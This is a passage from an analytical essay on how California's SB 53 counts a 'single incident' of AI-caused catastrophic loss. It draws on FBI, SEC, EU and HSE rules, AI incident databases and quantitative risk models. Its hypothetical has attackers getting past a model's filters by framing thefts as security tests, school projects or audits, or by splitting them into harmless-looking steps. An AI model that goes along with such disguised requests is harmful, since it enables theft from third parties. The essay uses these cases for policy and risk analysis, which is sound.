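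The phrase shows only that an incident must contain at least one act by the model. We need another criterion for which acts belong together, and the attacker's plan is a natural candidate. One person arranged the 10,000 withdrawals for one purpose, which is a reason to group them but not to add a withdrawal that a stranger arranged.

### Incident or pattern?

In ordinary speech, an incident has a time, a place and participants. Official crime statistics use the word in much the same way. The FBI's *NIBRS User Manual* (2025), the guide for American police on recording crimes for a national database, defines an incident as one or more offenses that the same offender, or a group "acting in concert", commits at the same time and place. If the offenders did not act in concert, police should report more than one incident.

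The manual applies this rule strictly. In one of its examples, two robbers hold up a bar, and one of them rapes a customer in the restroom without the other's knowledge. The manual counts two incidents, even though the robbers left the bar together. The 400 thieves are far less connected to one another, so under this rule they account for at least 400 incidents.

However, the FBI has a reason to define "incident" narrowly that doesn't apply to SB 53. In its database, the arrest of any offender clears every offense in the incident. If police recorded the 2,000 thefts as one incident, they could close all the cases after catching one thief. The manual is good evidence of what people who deal with crime mean by "incident", but a legislature regulating developers could have used the word more broadly.

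Six months of unrelated thefts would more naturally be called a pattern. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to track such patterns. They argue that a raw count of incidents is misleading because it also rises when more people use AI or when victims become more willing to report harm. They instead estimate trends in harm and in how widely people use the systems, and classify the result as escalating, mitigating, concentrating, receding or unclassifiable. This method would show whether the thefts were becoming more common for a given amount of use. It would count each theft as a separate entry in the data and treat the six-month wave as a trend across those entries.

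People sometimes use "incident" for a series of events, as the OECD's definition allows, but usually only when something more than a shared tool connects the events.

### One attacker with many victims

Even if crimes by attackers who don't know each other are separate incidents, one attacker's crimes might be one incident or several. For example, the most damaging of the 400 thieves took $180 million. If that money came from three banks that each lost $60 million, the thefts could count as one incident or three.

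The FBI manual allows police to record continuing crimes at different times and places as one incident if they consider them "a single criminal transaction". Its example is a programmer who embezzled $70,000 from a bank over 18 months. But the bank was the only victim, and the manual mentions this in explaining why the thefts count as one incident, so the example doesn't settle how to count thefts from three banks.

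The FBI's *Serial Murder*, a report on a symposium of specialists, is readier to treat one offender's crimes as separate. It describes mass murder as several killings during the same incident, and defines serial murder as two or more killings by the same offender "in separate events". Its examples include two snipers who shot 13 people around Washington, D.C., over three weeks and demanded money to stop. The shootings had the same perpetrators and arguably one plan, but the report classes them as serial murder, and therefore as separate events.

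The number of incidents in these examples depends on whether the attacker carried out one continuous operation, not on the number of victims. A mass murderer kills many people in one incident, while a serial murderer may kill only two, in separate incidents. If the thief's agent broke into a payment company that all three banks used and emptied their accounts overnight, the $180 million came from one incident. If it broke into the banks separately in March, May and August, there were three incidents of $60 million each.

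| One attacker's conduct | Incidents | Largest incident | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robs three banks overnight through a shared payment company | 1 | $180 million | No |
| Breaks into the same three banks separately over six months | 3 | $60 million | No |
| Breaks into 12 banks separately over a year | 12 | $100 million | No |
| Runs one fake investment that takes just over $500 each from two million people | 1 | Just over $1 billion | Yes |

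Under the per-attacker reading, an incident covers only the conduct of one attacker, or of one group working together, but that conduct can count as more than one incident. The removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" from SB 53's July draft supports this reading.

AI agents make continuity harder to judge, since they can work day and night without the breaks that usually separate one person's crimes. A thief might tell an agent to steal whatever it can and leave it running for six months. Those thefts shouldn't count as one incident just because the thief gave one instruction, since the count would then depend on how many prompts the thief typed. A more sensible test would be whether the losses came through the same means, such as one stolen password, one fraudulent offer or one set of accounts for collecting the money.

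### Four hundred separate decisions

The company decided once to release the model, but the thieves decided whom to rob, how often and for how much. If each had stopped after one theft of average size, the same release would have led to $400 million in losses, which is below the threshold under every reading. This makes it odd to treat the release as the whole incident, when the losses depended so heavily on what 400 other people chose to do.

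A supporter of the release reading can reply that the total of many independent choices is easier to predict than any single choice. Suppose the model has a million users, and each has a 1 in 2,500 chance of using it to steal. The company should expect 400 thieves. If the users decide independently, the standard deviation is about 20, so the number will almost certainly be between 340 and 460. SB 53 concerns foreseeable risks, and the company could foresee this total far better than it could foresee any one theft.

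The fact that the thefts are predictable is a good reason to expect the company to prepare for them, but it doesn't make them one incident. An insurer that can predict 400 burglaries next year still counts each one separately.

In ordinary speech, however, independent choices can still produce a single incident. If 50 people loot a supermarket during a power cut, each for their own reasons, a newspaper would probably report one incident of looting, although the FBI's rule would separate the looters unless they acted in concert. The looting happened at one time and place, while the attackers' thefts did not. The attackers' independence therefore strongly supports counting separate incidents only because their attacks were also scattered.

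### Can a developer tell when it has crossed the line?

A company that faces penalties should be able to tell when its duties begin. According to Goodwin, failing to report required information violates SB 53, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity.

Adding up all the thefts would make it hard to tell when losses crossed the $1 billion threshold. At about 11 thefts a day, averaging $1 million each, the total would pass $1 billion after roughly three months. The theft that pushed the total past the threshold might be worth only $20,000, and the company might never hear of it. It would be much easier to notice one agent stealing $1.2 billion in a night.

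Research on monitoring supports this concern. Sidhu and colleagues warn that developers may be unable to detect incidents whose effects are spread out, and may depend entirely on reports from the people affected. A study they cite found that even for operational failures in generative AI cloud services, humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The theft victims are also outsiders who may not know which model the attackers used.

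But SB 53 reduces the risk of unfairness by starting the 15-day reporting period when the developer discovers the incident, not when the harm occurs. A company that couldn't have known the total would have a good argument that it did not report late. Counting by attacker also requires difficult investigation, since the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

The penalties are also modest. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the law as "preventive, not punitive", with more emphasis on transparency than on liability. However, the law's exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith does not cover the duty to report, so a company that honestly misunderstood "single incident" could not rely on it.

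The notice argument is therefore a moderate reason for a court to avoid a broad reading that the statute doesn't clearly state. It wouldn't count against a regulation that set out how developers should add up losses, because developers would know the rule in advance.

### Sudden disasters and accumulated losses

The policy case for counting each attacker separately is that laws on catastrophic risk are meant for sudden disasters that ordinary institutions cannot handle. If a thief takes $5 million from a bank, the police can investigate, an insurer can compensate the bank and the bank can sue. Four hundred such thieves would give these institutions much more work, but of the same kind. By contrast, a chemical attack that injures 80 people in one town may leave the local hospitals unable to treat everyone.

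Safety regulators in other fields treat concentrated harm as a separate problem. *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on major accident hazards from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes societal risk as "large numbers of people being killed in one go". For a major industrial site, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

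An accident that killed exactly 50 people at that rate would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year. HSE separately limits the risk of death for any one member of the public to 1 in 10,000 a year. If 10,000 people lived near the site and each faced that risk, an average of one of them would die each year, so in this example the limit for a single disaster is 100 times as strict. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties is similar to HSE's, although HSE counts only deaths and says its criterion may not suit very different kinds of risk.

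The distinction also matches how people often talk about catastrophe. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson compares the Kaprun train accident in Austria, which killed 155 people, with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010. The regional governor called the train accident a catastrophe, but few people would call the road deaths one. The legal scholar Richard Posner's definition explains the difference, because it requires harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what came before.

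But Stefánsson also gives an example that favors adding the thefts together. Suppose a government raises the speed limit, and 155 more people die in road accidents over four months. We might regard their deaths as one catastrophe, because one policy caused them. Releasing a model that leads to 2,000 thefts is rather like raising the speed limit. Even so, nobody would say the 155 people died in a single accident. The example is a good reason to call accumulated harm catastrophic, but SB 53's test for catastrophe includes the word "incident".

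It is also doubtful that the public wants the law to focus on concentrated harm. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) reviewed studies of how people choose between risks that concentrate deaths in one event and risks that spread them out. In 13 of the 19 results in their table, people accepted the more concentrated risk. In three they avoided it, and three were mixed. The choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives, so they are weak evidence of what people would want after a real disaster. Still, they give little support to the idea that people care much more about 50 deaths in one event than about 50 separate deaths.

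A catastrophe can also result from many people's combined actions rather than one sudden event. *Economics of Catastrophes* uses the AIDS epidemic as an example. According to the findings in SB 53, incident reporting should inform the authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks", which could easily include a growing wave of thefts.

The objection is strongest for financial losses. The thefts do $2 billion of damage whether they count as one incident or many, and a bank that loses $1 million is no better off if the thieves didn't know each other. The policy case may also rely too heavily on existing law, since the police would have to find 400 people and the victims would struggle to hold the developer liable as an accomplice.

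Insurers worry about accumulated losses too. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's faulty agent, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once. The thefts are spread over six months and average only $1 million, so they are much less dangerous to insurers than a thousand simultaneous losses.

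Losses of $2 billion would probably not overwhelm the insurance industry. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that insurers restricted terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, 20 times as much. A single theft of $1.1 billion would be even easier to absorb, yet it would pass SB 53's threshold. The capacity of ordinary institutions to absorb losses therefore can't explain why the law should cover that theft but not 2,000 thefts totaling $2 billion.

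HSE's approach also shows that a regulator can take sudden disasters especially seriously without ignoring scattered harm. HSE set a limit on individual risk. It also took firm enforcement action when some landlords skipped simple gas safety checks in rented homes, even though the average member of the public had only a 1 in 1,510,000 chance each year of dying from the use of gas. SB 53 has a threshold for concentrated harm but no separate one for losses that accumulate across incidents. The legislature has good reason to add one, but a court can't do so by ignoring the word "single".

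## Can a shared cause short of the release be the incident?

Under the shared-cause reading, a court could add together the 1,250 thefts disguised as security tests, but not the other 750, because the incident must still be "single". The specific failure that connects the thefts could be a weak filter, a leaked employee password for a version of the model without safeguards, or a faulty update that switches the filters off.

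Some regulators already count this way, though their rules concern companies' own losses and customers, not harm to strangers.

### Several attackers, one vulnerability

The closest rule is a 2023 U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requirement that public companies disclose any material cybersecurity incident, meaning one that a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider important. The rule defines an incident as "an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related unauthorized occurrences", on or through the company's information systems, that endangers those systems or the information in them.

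The SEC's explanation in the Federal Register (2023) gives two examples of a series. In one, the same attacker repeatedly makes small attacks on one company. In the other, attacks from "multiple actors exploiting the same vulnerability" together do material harm to the company's business. The second example closely resembles 250 strangers using one weakness. The SEC calls those attacks "related" without explaining why, but the shared vulnerability is probably enough, since the example mentions no other connection.

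The SEC had first proposed a broader duty that would have required companies to disclose minor incidents once they became material in total. Many companies and trade groups objected that there were too many minor events to track. Others asked which events to group and over what period, and some suggested looking back one or two years. The SEC dropped the proposal and instead added the words about a related series to its definition, and it set no time limit.

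Both sides in California can use this history. The SEC said that "cybersecurity incident" was a broad term, so the added words may only confirm what it already covered. But the SEC added them to answer much the same question that SB 53 leaves open, and the SEC's definition does not contain the word "single".

The rule also measures a different harm. If the 250 thieves robbed 100 listed banks, each bank would consider only what the thefts meant for its own shareholders. The Federal Register text refers to "the same incident that affects multiple registrants" (companies that file reports with the SEC), which implies that one incident can affect many companies. But no company has to add up the losses at all of them.

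### The same apparent root cause

Two European Union regulations are more exact about what connects the events. One is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which applies to banks, payment companies and other financial firms. It treats recurring incidents, none of them major individually, as one major incident if they meet all of these conditions:

- They have occurred at least twice within six months.
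- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Firms must check for recurring incidents every month, although the smallest are exempt.

The other is Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which covers cloud services, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and several other digital businesses. It belongs to NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law. It has the same conditions on timing and root cause. The third condition is that the incidents together cause, or could cause, a direct financial loss to the company of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower.

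According to both regulations, such incidents can indicate "significant deficiencies and weaknesses" in how a company manages risk. That reason applies equally to an AI developer. If 250 people get past the same filter over six months, the company's monitoring has probably failed too.

The rules differ from SB 53 mainly in whose harm they count.

| Rule | What connects the events | Time limit | Whose harm counts |
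|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | They are "related" | None | The reporting company's, as its shareholders would see it |
| EU financial-sector rule | Same apparent root cause | At least two within six months | The firm's own costs, and the number of clients and transactions affected |
| NIS2 rule | Same apparent root cause | At least two within six months | The company's own direct financial loss |
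| SB 53 | No rule | None | Anyone's |

If five of the thieves robbed the same bank, the bank could combine those thefts under the financial-sector rule, provided they had the same apparent cause. It would not add thefts from other banks. It would count its customers' losses toward its costs only if it was liable for the money or compensated them. Each company therefore adds up events it can see in its own records, while an AI developer would have to add up the losses of people it has no dealings with.

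The NIS2 rule doesn't help with the twenty chemical attacks either, because it combines recurring incidents only for financial loss. This is probably because one death, or considerable damage to one person's health, is enough to make an incident significant. A California rule on shared causes would need its own provision for adding up casualties.

### The $1.25 billion weakness under the EU conditions

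Suppose California adopted the EU's three conditions but kept its own $1 billion threshold and counted everyone's losses. No single theft would count as catastrophic, because the largest took $60 million.

The thefts easily meet the timing condition, because two within six months would have been enough and there were 1,250, or about seven a day. The condition would be harder to apply if the weakness had lasted longer. If the same $1.25 billion in thefts were spread evenly over a year, any six-month period would include only $625 million. It is unclear from the EU text whether the total may include thefts from outside a six-month period, or whether two thefts within six months are enough to bring in all the others.

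The thefts also seem to have the same apparent root cause, because the filters failed each time to recognize a theft disguised as a security test. Since the cause only has to be apparent, a company can act on what it seems to be before proving exactly why the filters failed. A bank might attribute the same theft to a different cause, such as an employee's weak password, but the developer would look for the cause on its own side.

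The total of $1.25 billion then passes the $1 billion threshold. If the losses came at an even pace, they would reach about $833 million after four months and $1.04 billion after five, so a company that checked monthly and knew what the victims had lost would see at its fifth check that they had passed the threshold.

The outcome depends entirely on changing whose losses count. Under the NIS2 rule as written, the developer would count only its own losses, such as the cost of investigating the thefts and any compensation it paid. Those losses could well exceed €500,000, but they would be a tiny fraction of $1.25 billion.

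### How databases record repeated harm

Public databases of AI incidents have had to decide how to group cases like these, although their decisions don't affect anyone's legal duties. The OECD definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, is the broadest because it includes single events, circumstances and series of events. A filter that stays weak for six months is arguably a circumstance, and the thefts are arguably a series. But the definition does not specify how the events in a series must be connected, so all 2,000 thefts could also count as one series.

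The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection run largely by volunteers and researchers, has a more precise concept, the "variant". In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed using this term for a repeat case that has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. In their example, a facial recognition system at a checkpoint keeps misidentifying people. Editors would record the first misidentification as an incident and attach the later ones to it as variants.

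This is close to the shared-cause reading, but it better supports grouping the thefts than counting them as one incident. McGregor and colleagues introduced variants because human editors could not write a full entry for every repetition. The database's current rules, in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), define a variant as "a distinct incident". The 1,250 thefts would therefore be one original incident and 1,249 variants, each still an incident. The guide calls a vulnerability that is not yet tied to a harmful event an "issue", so the weakness itself would not be an incident before anyone exploited it.

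The database uses different units for different cases. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that accidents involving the same model of self-driving car have separate entries. They also describe a Dutch scandal in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of benefit fraud, and see a tension between recording it as one event and recording one incident per family. The thefts resemble the car accidents because each has its own date and victim.

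The sexualized images that Grok users made are the best real test because many people made them without coordinating. The AI Incident Database records them all as one incident, *Incident 1329*, dated December 25, 2025, with 29 news reports and other documents attached. It also has a separate entry, *Incident 1385*, for images of one woman made after she was killed in Minneapolis, which an editor's note describes as part of the larger incident. The 2026 guide allows both entries if each is useful and has enough evidence.

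The OECD's monitor, which collects news stories automatically, made at least eight entries about the same images in under six weeks, including *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues explain that the monitor processes news in four-day windows, so later stories about an incident can become new entries. The repeated entries probably reflect this process more than any view about what counts as one incident.

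Even the single entry in the AI Incident Database only weakly supports the shared-cause reading, because its description of the wave doesn't identify a specific failure. Itties the images together by system, platform and kind of harm, which is closer to the release reading. The Guardian's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI generates images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (2026) reports a possible common cause, the "lapses in safeguards" that Grok's account blamed for images of children. But "lapses" could mean one failure or several, and a chatbot's explanation of its own behavior is poor evidence of what went wrong.

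### How far back does a cause go?

Any failure has earlier causes. The filters may have missed the disguise because the company trained them on too few examples, perhaps because it was in a hurry to release the model. Tracing the causes back far enough leads to the release itself, and counting the shared cause as the incident then means counting the release as the incident.

We can also define the cause more narrowly. Suppose the filters missed the disguise in English and in other languages for slightly different technical reasons. Of the 250 attackers, 130 wrote in English and took $650 million, and the other 120 wrote in other languages and took $600 million. Suppose also that 60 of the remaining 150 attackers told the model the theft was for some other innocent purpose, such as a school project, and took $300 million.

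| Description of the cause | Losses | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters missed the security-test disguise in English | $650 million | No |
| Filters missed it in other languages | $600 million | No |
| Filters missed it in any language | $1.25 billion | Yes |
| Filters accepted any innocent purpose a user gave | $1.55 billion | Yes |
| The company tested its safeguards too little | $2 billion | Yes |

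All five descriptions could be true at once. A developer would have reason to prefer the narrow ones, and a regulator the broad ones.

A workable limit would be to group only the thefts that one repair would have stopped. If a single change to the filters would have caught the disguise in every language, the thefts that used it share a cause regardless of language. If the company would have needed a separate change to catch the false school projects, those thefts have a different cause. Withdrawing the model would not count as a repair, because it would also stop every lawful use. Engineers could still disagree about what one change would achieve, and some measures, such as checking customers' identities, might have deterred most of the thieves whatever trick they used.

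For ordinary software, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program partly solves this problem by giving each known flaw an agreed identifier, so investigators can tell whether two attacks exploited the same flaw. Paeth and colleagues found no comparably successful shared practice for reporting AI incidents. A model's weaknesses may also be harder to tell apart, since they can come from its training rather than from a particular line of code.

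Gomez and colleagues propose grouping AI incidents that share a root cause within a set period, an approach based partly on the EU's financial-sector rule. They allow for technical, contextual and "capability" causes. The capability category could be very broad, because all 2,000 thefts depended on the model's ability to steal. Their approach may suit an early-warning system, where grouping too many cases only leads someone to take a closer look. It suits a legal threshold less well, because how cases are grouped could determine whether a company has broken the law.

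### Combined weaknesses and partial fixes

Attackers may need to exploit more than one weakness. Suppose 100 of the 250 thieves had to disguise the theft as a security test and also split it into steps that each looked harmless, and these 100 took $500 million in total. If each theft could belong to only one cause, assigning these thefts to the second weakness would leave $750 million under the first, which is below the threshold.

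It would be better to count a theft under every weakness it needed. The disguise would then still account for $1.25 billion, and the $500 million would also count under the other weakness. Counting the $500 million twice would inflate a table of total losses, but it does no harm here because the law applies the threshold to each incident separately.

The opposite problem arises if some attackers didn't need the weakness. If the filters had stopped them, determined thieves might have found another way past. If that is true of 50 of the 250 thieves, and each took the average $5 million, only $1 billion of the losses depended on the weakness, which does not pass the threshold. Nobody could reliably establish this for each thief, but a rule could avoid the difficulty by considering only how the attackers actually got past the safeguards.

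It is also unclear when an incident with a shared cause ends. The European Commission regulation measures a financial firm's incident until the firm resolves it. That works well for a leaked password, which the company can cancel, but less well for a filter. Suppose that after three months and $700 million in losses, the company updates its filters to catch fake security tests. Thieves then describe their thefts as insurance audits and take another $550 million. The losses pass the threshold only if the update didn't end the first incident, because then they total $1.25 billion.

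A company should not be able to restart the count by blocking a few words. But if partial repairs never ended an incident, a company that promptly fixed most of a problem would be no better off than one that did nothing. The most reasonable rule is that the incident continues if the new trick works for the same reason as the old one. A later theft that depends on a different failure would begin a new incident.

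The databases differed on this point in the Grok case. The OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) is a new entry for images made after xAI and the platform X introduced restrictions. The AI Incident Database instead added later coverage to Incident 1329, including a report that the stand-alone Grok app still produced such images after X had limited the tool. Neither entry gives a reason for the choice.

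Publishing a model's weights makes the problem worse, because the company cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. A weakness in those copies may last indefinitely, so the losses it causes could accumulate for years, much as they would if the release were the incident.

### Does "single incident" reach this far?

The shared-cause reading gives the word "single" some effect and fits the purpose of SB 53 fairly well. Those are reasons to adopt such a rule, but it is less clear that California has done so.

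When other lawmakers and regulators wanted to combine events, they stated what must connect them. The SEC wrote "related", the EU wrote "same apparent root cause", and Congress wrote "same origin" for oil spills. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents, quotes another example from the EU's AI Act, under which one form of "widespread infringement" must have "common features", occur concurrently in at least three member states and be committed by the same operator. SB 53 has no comparable wording, though early drafts of SB 1047 did.

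The EU's wording fits the shared-cause reading especially poorly. Both regulations use the plural "incidents" for the events, then require companies to consider them collectively as one. That requirement would be unnecessary if events with the same root cause were already a single incident.

SB 53 also requires the model itself to do one of the things the statute lists, and a failed filter may be separate software that does none of them. A court could treat the wave of thefts as the incident and the weakness as only what connects them, but it would have to find that connection outside the statute's text.

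The wording could more easily cover a short and distinct failure. Suppose a faulty update switches off the company's filters on a Friday night, and 250 strangers notice and steal $1.25 billion before engineers restore the filters on Sunday. Many people would call that a single incident, as they might the looting of the supermarket. A weakness that the same 250 people discover separately over six months is also a single cause, but an ordinary reader would more likely call it a flaw that led to many incidents.

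## How does the count affect risk assessment before any harm?

A developer has to decide how to count incidents before any court does, when it assesses the foreseeable risks of a model it plans to release. No thefts have happened yet, so the developer can only estimate how many people will misuse the model and how much damage each could do. How it counts incidents determines what it should calculate from those estimates.

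### Total harm and the chance of one huge attack

One measure is expected total harm, the average loss over all the ways that events could turn out:

expected total harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 400 thieves each make 20 attempts, succeed in a quarter of them and steal $1 million each time they succeed, the expected total loss is $2 billion.

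Another measure is the chance that at least one attacker causes an incident above the threshold. If N attackers act independently and each has a chance p of causing such an incident, this is:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Each attacker stays below the threshold with probability 1 − p, so all N stay below it with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one attacker passes it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

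Suppose 1,000 attackers each independently have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

| Attackers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance | Chance of at least one incident above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

More attackers therefore raise catastrophic risk even under the per-attacker reading, because each one is another chance of a very large attack. A developer still has to consider how many attackers there are, even if the law counts them separately. Keeping half of the 1,000 attackers off the service would reduce the risk to 39%, and halving each attacker's chance would reduce it by almost exactly the same amount.

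The result also depends on the period the developer considers, and SB 53 doesn't specify one. If 1,000 new attackers arrive each year, the risk is 63% over one year and 95% over three.

The hardest number to estimate is p, the chance that any one attacker causes a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 people have already misused a model and none has caused one. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, this is consistent with a p of up to about 3 in 1,000, and at that rate the next 1,000 attackers would have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. The record is even less reassuring if the next model is more capable, because p could be higher.

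### When the two measures disagree

The two measures can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose 100,000 people use one model to run small scams that take $50,000 each, and the chance that any one of them takes more than $1 billion is 1 in 10 billion. Ten skilled groups use another model, and each has a 1% chance of carrying out a $2 billion attack and otherwise takes nothing.

| | Many small scams | A few skilled groups |
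|---|---|---|
| Expected total harm | $5 billion | $200 million |
| Chance that the total passes $1 billion | Almost 100% | 9.6% |
| Chance that one attacker passes $1 billion | 0.001% | 9.6% |

The model used for scams is much more dangerous than the other model under the release reading, but it presents almost no catastrophic risk under the per-attacker reading, even though its expected harm is 25 times as high as the other model's. A developer using the per-attacker reading could truthfully report a negligible catastrophic risk while expecting $5 billion of losses.

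SB 53 refers to a risk of harm above a threshold, so under every reading, including the release reading, the developer needs to estimate the probability of exceeding that threshold. Expected total harm alone doesn't provide this probability. For example, a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion loss has an expected harm of $2 billion, but by far the most likely outcome is no loss.

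### When attackers succeed or fail together

The formula for the probability of at least one huge attack assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently. That's often unrealistic when they all use the same model, because a trick that works for one may work for everyone.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious weakness its developer hasn't found. Each of 1,000 attackers has a 1% chance of causing an incident above the threshold if the weakness exists, and no chance if it doesn't. Each attacker's overall chance is still 1 in 1,000, and the expected number of catastrophes is still one. But the chance of at least one falls from 63% to 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the weakness doesn't exist. If it does exist, the expected number of catastrophes is ten. Assuming independence would therefore overstate the chance of at least one catastrophe and understate the chance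 of many.

For small thefts, correlation can make the total more likely to pass the threshold. Suppose 1,000 would-be thieves each have a 20% chance of taking $4 million, so the expected total is $800 million. If they succeed independently, the total will probably be within $100 million of that, and it has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing $1 billion. Now suppose they all depend on one weakness, which has a 20% chance of existing. They will take either $4 billion or nothing, so the chance of passing $1 billion is 20%, even though the expected total hasn't changed.

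That 20% counts as a catastrophic risk under the release and shared-cause readings, but not under the per-attacker reading, because no thief takes more than $4 million. The shared-cause reading has a practical advantage because, under it, the developer looks for single failures that would let many attackers succeed. Engineers can test for those before release more easily than they can predict how many criminals will sign up.

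### Estimating the inputs

Researchers have begun to estimate these inputs for real models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides misuse risk into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from each successful attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes this method as part of the small body of work the field is building on.

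The method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios by attacker, target and type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and the attack itself into steps.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, using past cases and statistics where they exist.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, mainly benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model could solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder.
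6. Combine the estimates by running many simulations.

The experts make their estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models as experts. As a check on the estimates without AI, they secretly changed three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, though the check involved only one reviewer. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks.

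The last step estimates the chance of at least one successful incident in a year and its expected impact. A successful incident here can be of any size, such as one ransom payment. To use this estimate for the per-attacker reading, a developer would have to redefine success as an attack that does more than $1 billion of damage.

This would be difficult, because the method's ranges express uncertainty about the average damage, not how much the damage varies from attack to attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate the total risk if a few attacks do far more damage than the rest, and they recommend modeling such extreme attacks separately. Those attacks are almost all that matters under the per-attacker reading.

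The method can represent a shared cause that affects several steps, such as an attacker's skill. But it doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although more people would presumably try if attacks worked more often. A widely known weakness could therefore raise both the number of attackers and their chance of success, and the estimate would be too low under every reading.

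### Adding up $67.9 billion of cybercrime

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) build on this method to propose common minimum thresholds for AI companies. Their basic measure for cyber and biological misuse is expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then add the results.

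One risk assessment starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divides this among ten kinds of attack. It then estimates how much harm would be added if anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a public service. For phishing, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, it assumes 16 million extra attempts a year, a 12% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, for a total of $19.2 billion a year.

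The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year. About 73% of this comes from phishing, simple malware, email fraud against businesses and ransomware attacks on small firms. The figures are illustrative, because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves. The $500 billion starting point could plausibly be between $100 billion and $1 trillion, which would put the total between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion. The figures also leave out any benefit from defenders using AI.

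Anterola and colleagues recognize that a total like this doesn't directly fit a law that refers to a single incident. They use $1 billion only as a rough reference for annual harm, and they note that most of the total comes from small attacks that are each far from a catastrophe. Elsewhere, though, they call the same figure a "statutory benchmark" and calculate that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of public access to keep annual harm below it. A company could meet this target without showing that it complied with SB 53, and under the per-attacker reading, missing it wouldn't prove a catastrophic risk.

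Their inputs can also produce a rough figure for that reading. Only two of the ten kinds of attack do more than $1 billion of damage on average:

- Disrupting critical infrastructure: 1.2 extra attempts a year, a 0.2% chance of success and $3 billion of damage per success.
- Attacks on a national scale: 0.24 extra attempts a year, a 0.1% chance of success and $10 billion of damage per success.

Together they produce about 0.0026 extra successes a year, or one every 380 years. The same calculation works for other ways of releasing the model.

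| Who can use the model | Extra harm per year | Extra attacks of a kind averaging over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | $135.8 billion | One every 190 years |
| Anyone, through a public service | $67.9 billion | One every 380 years |
| Anyone, with stronger safety filters | $39.3 billion | One every 840 years |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | One every 4,200 years |

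How misuse is counted affects how effective a safeguard looks. Limiting the model to vetted customers removes more than 99% of the expected harm but only 91% of the largest attacks, because Anterola and colleagues assume that state-backed hackers can often pose as legitimate customers. A company that cared only about total expected harm might conclude that vetting had almost solved the problem.

The rates in the last column are probably too low. They leave out attacks on software suppliers, which average $500 million in damage each and would succeed an extra 0.35 times a year through a public service. If one in ten of those successes did more than $1 billion of damage, including them would bring the combined rate to one every 27 years. The estimate also covers only additional attempts, so it omits any help the model gives to skilled attackers who would have tried anyway.

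SB 53 sets no minimum probability for a material risk, so even one event in 380 years might qualify. That rate is about 13 times the British safety regulator's proposed limit for major industrial accidents, which is one in 5,000 years, although that limit concerns deaths rather than money.

### Problems with using the total under the release reading

The $67.9 billion figure fits the release reading better, but not closely. It includes phishing and fraud that people commit with some help from a model, which SB 53's autonomy provision excludes if the human plays a meaningful role. It also relies on an estimate of cybercrime costs that includes spending on defense against it, while the statute counts property damage or loss.

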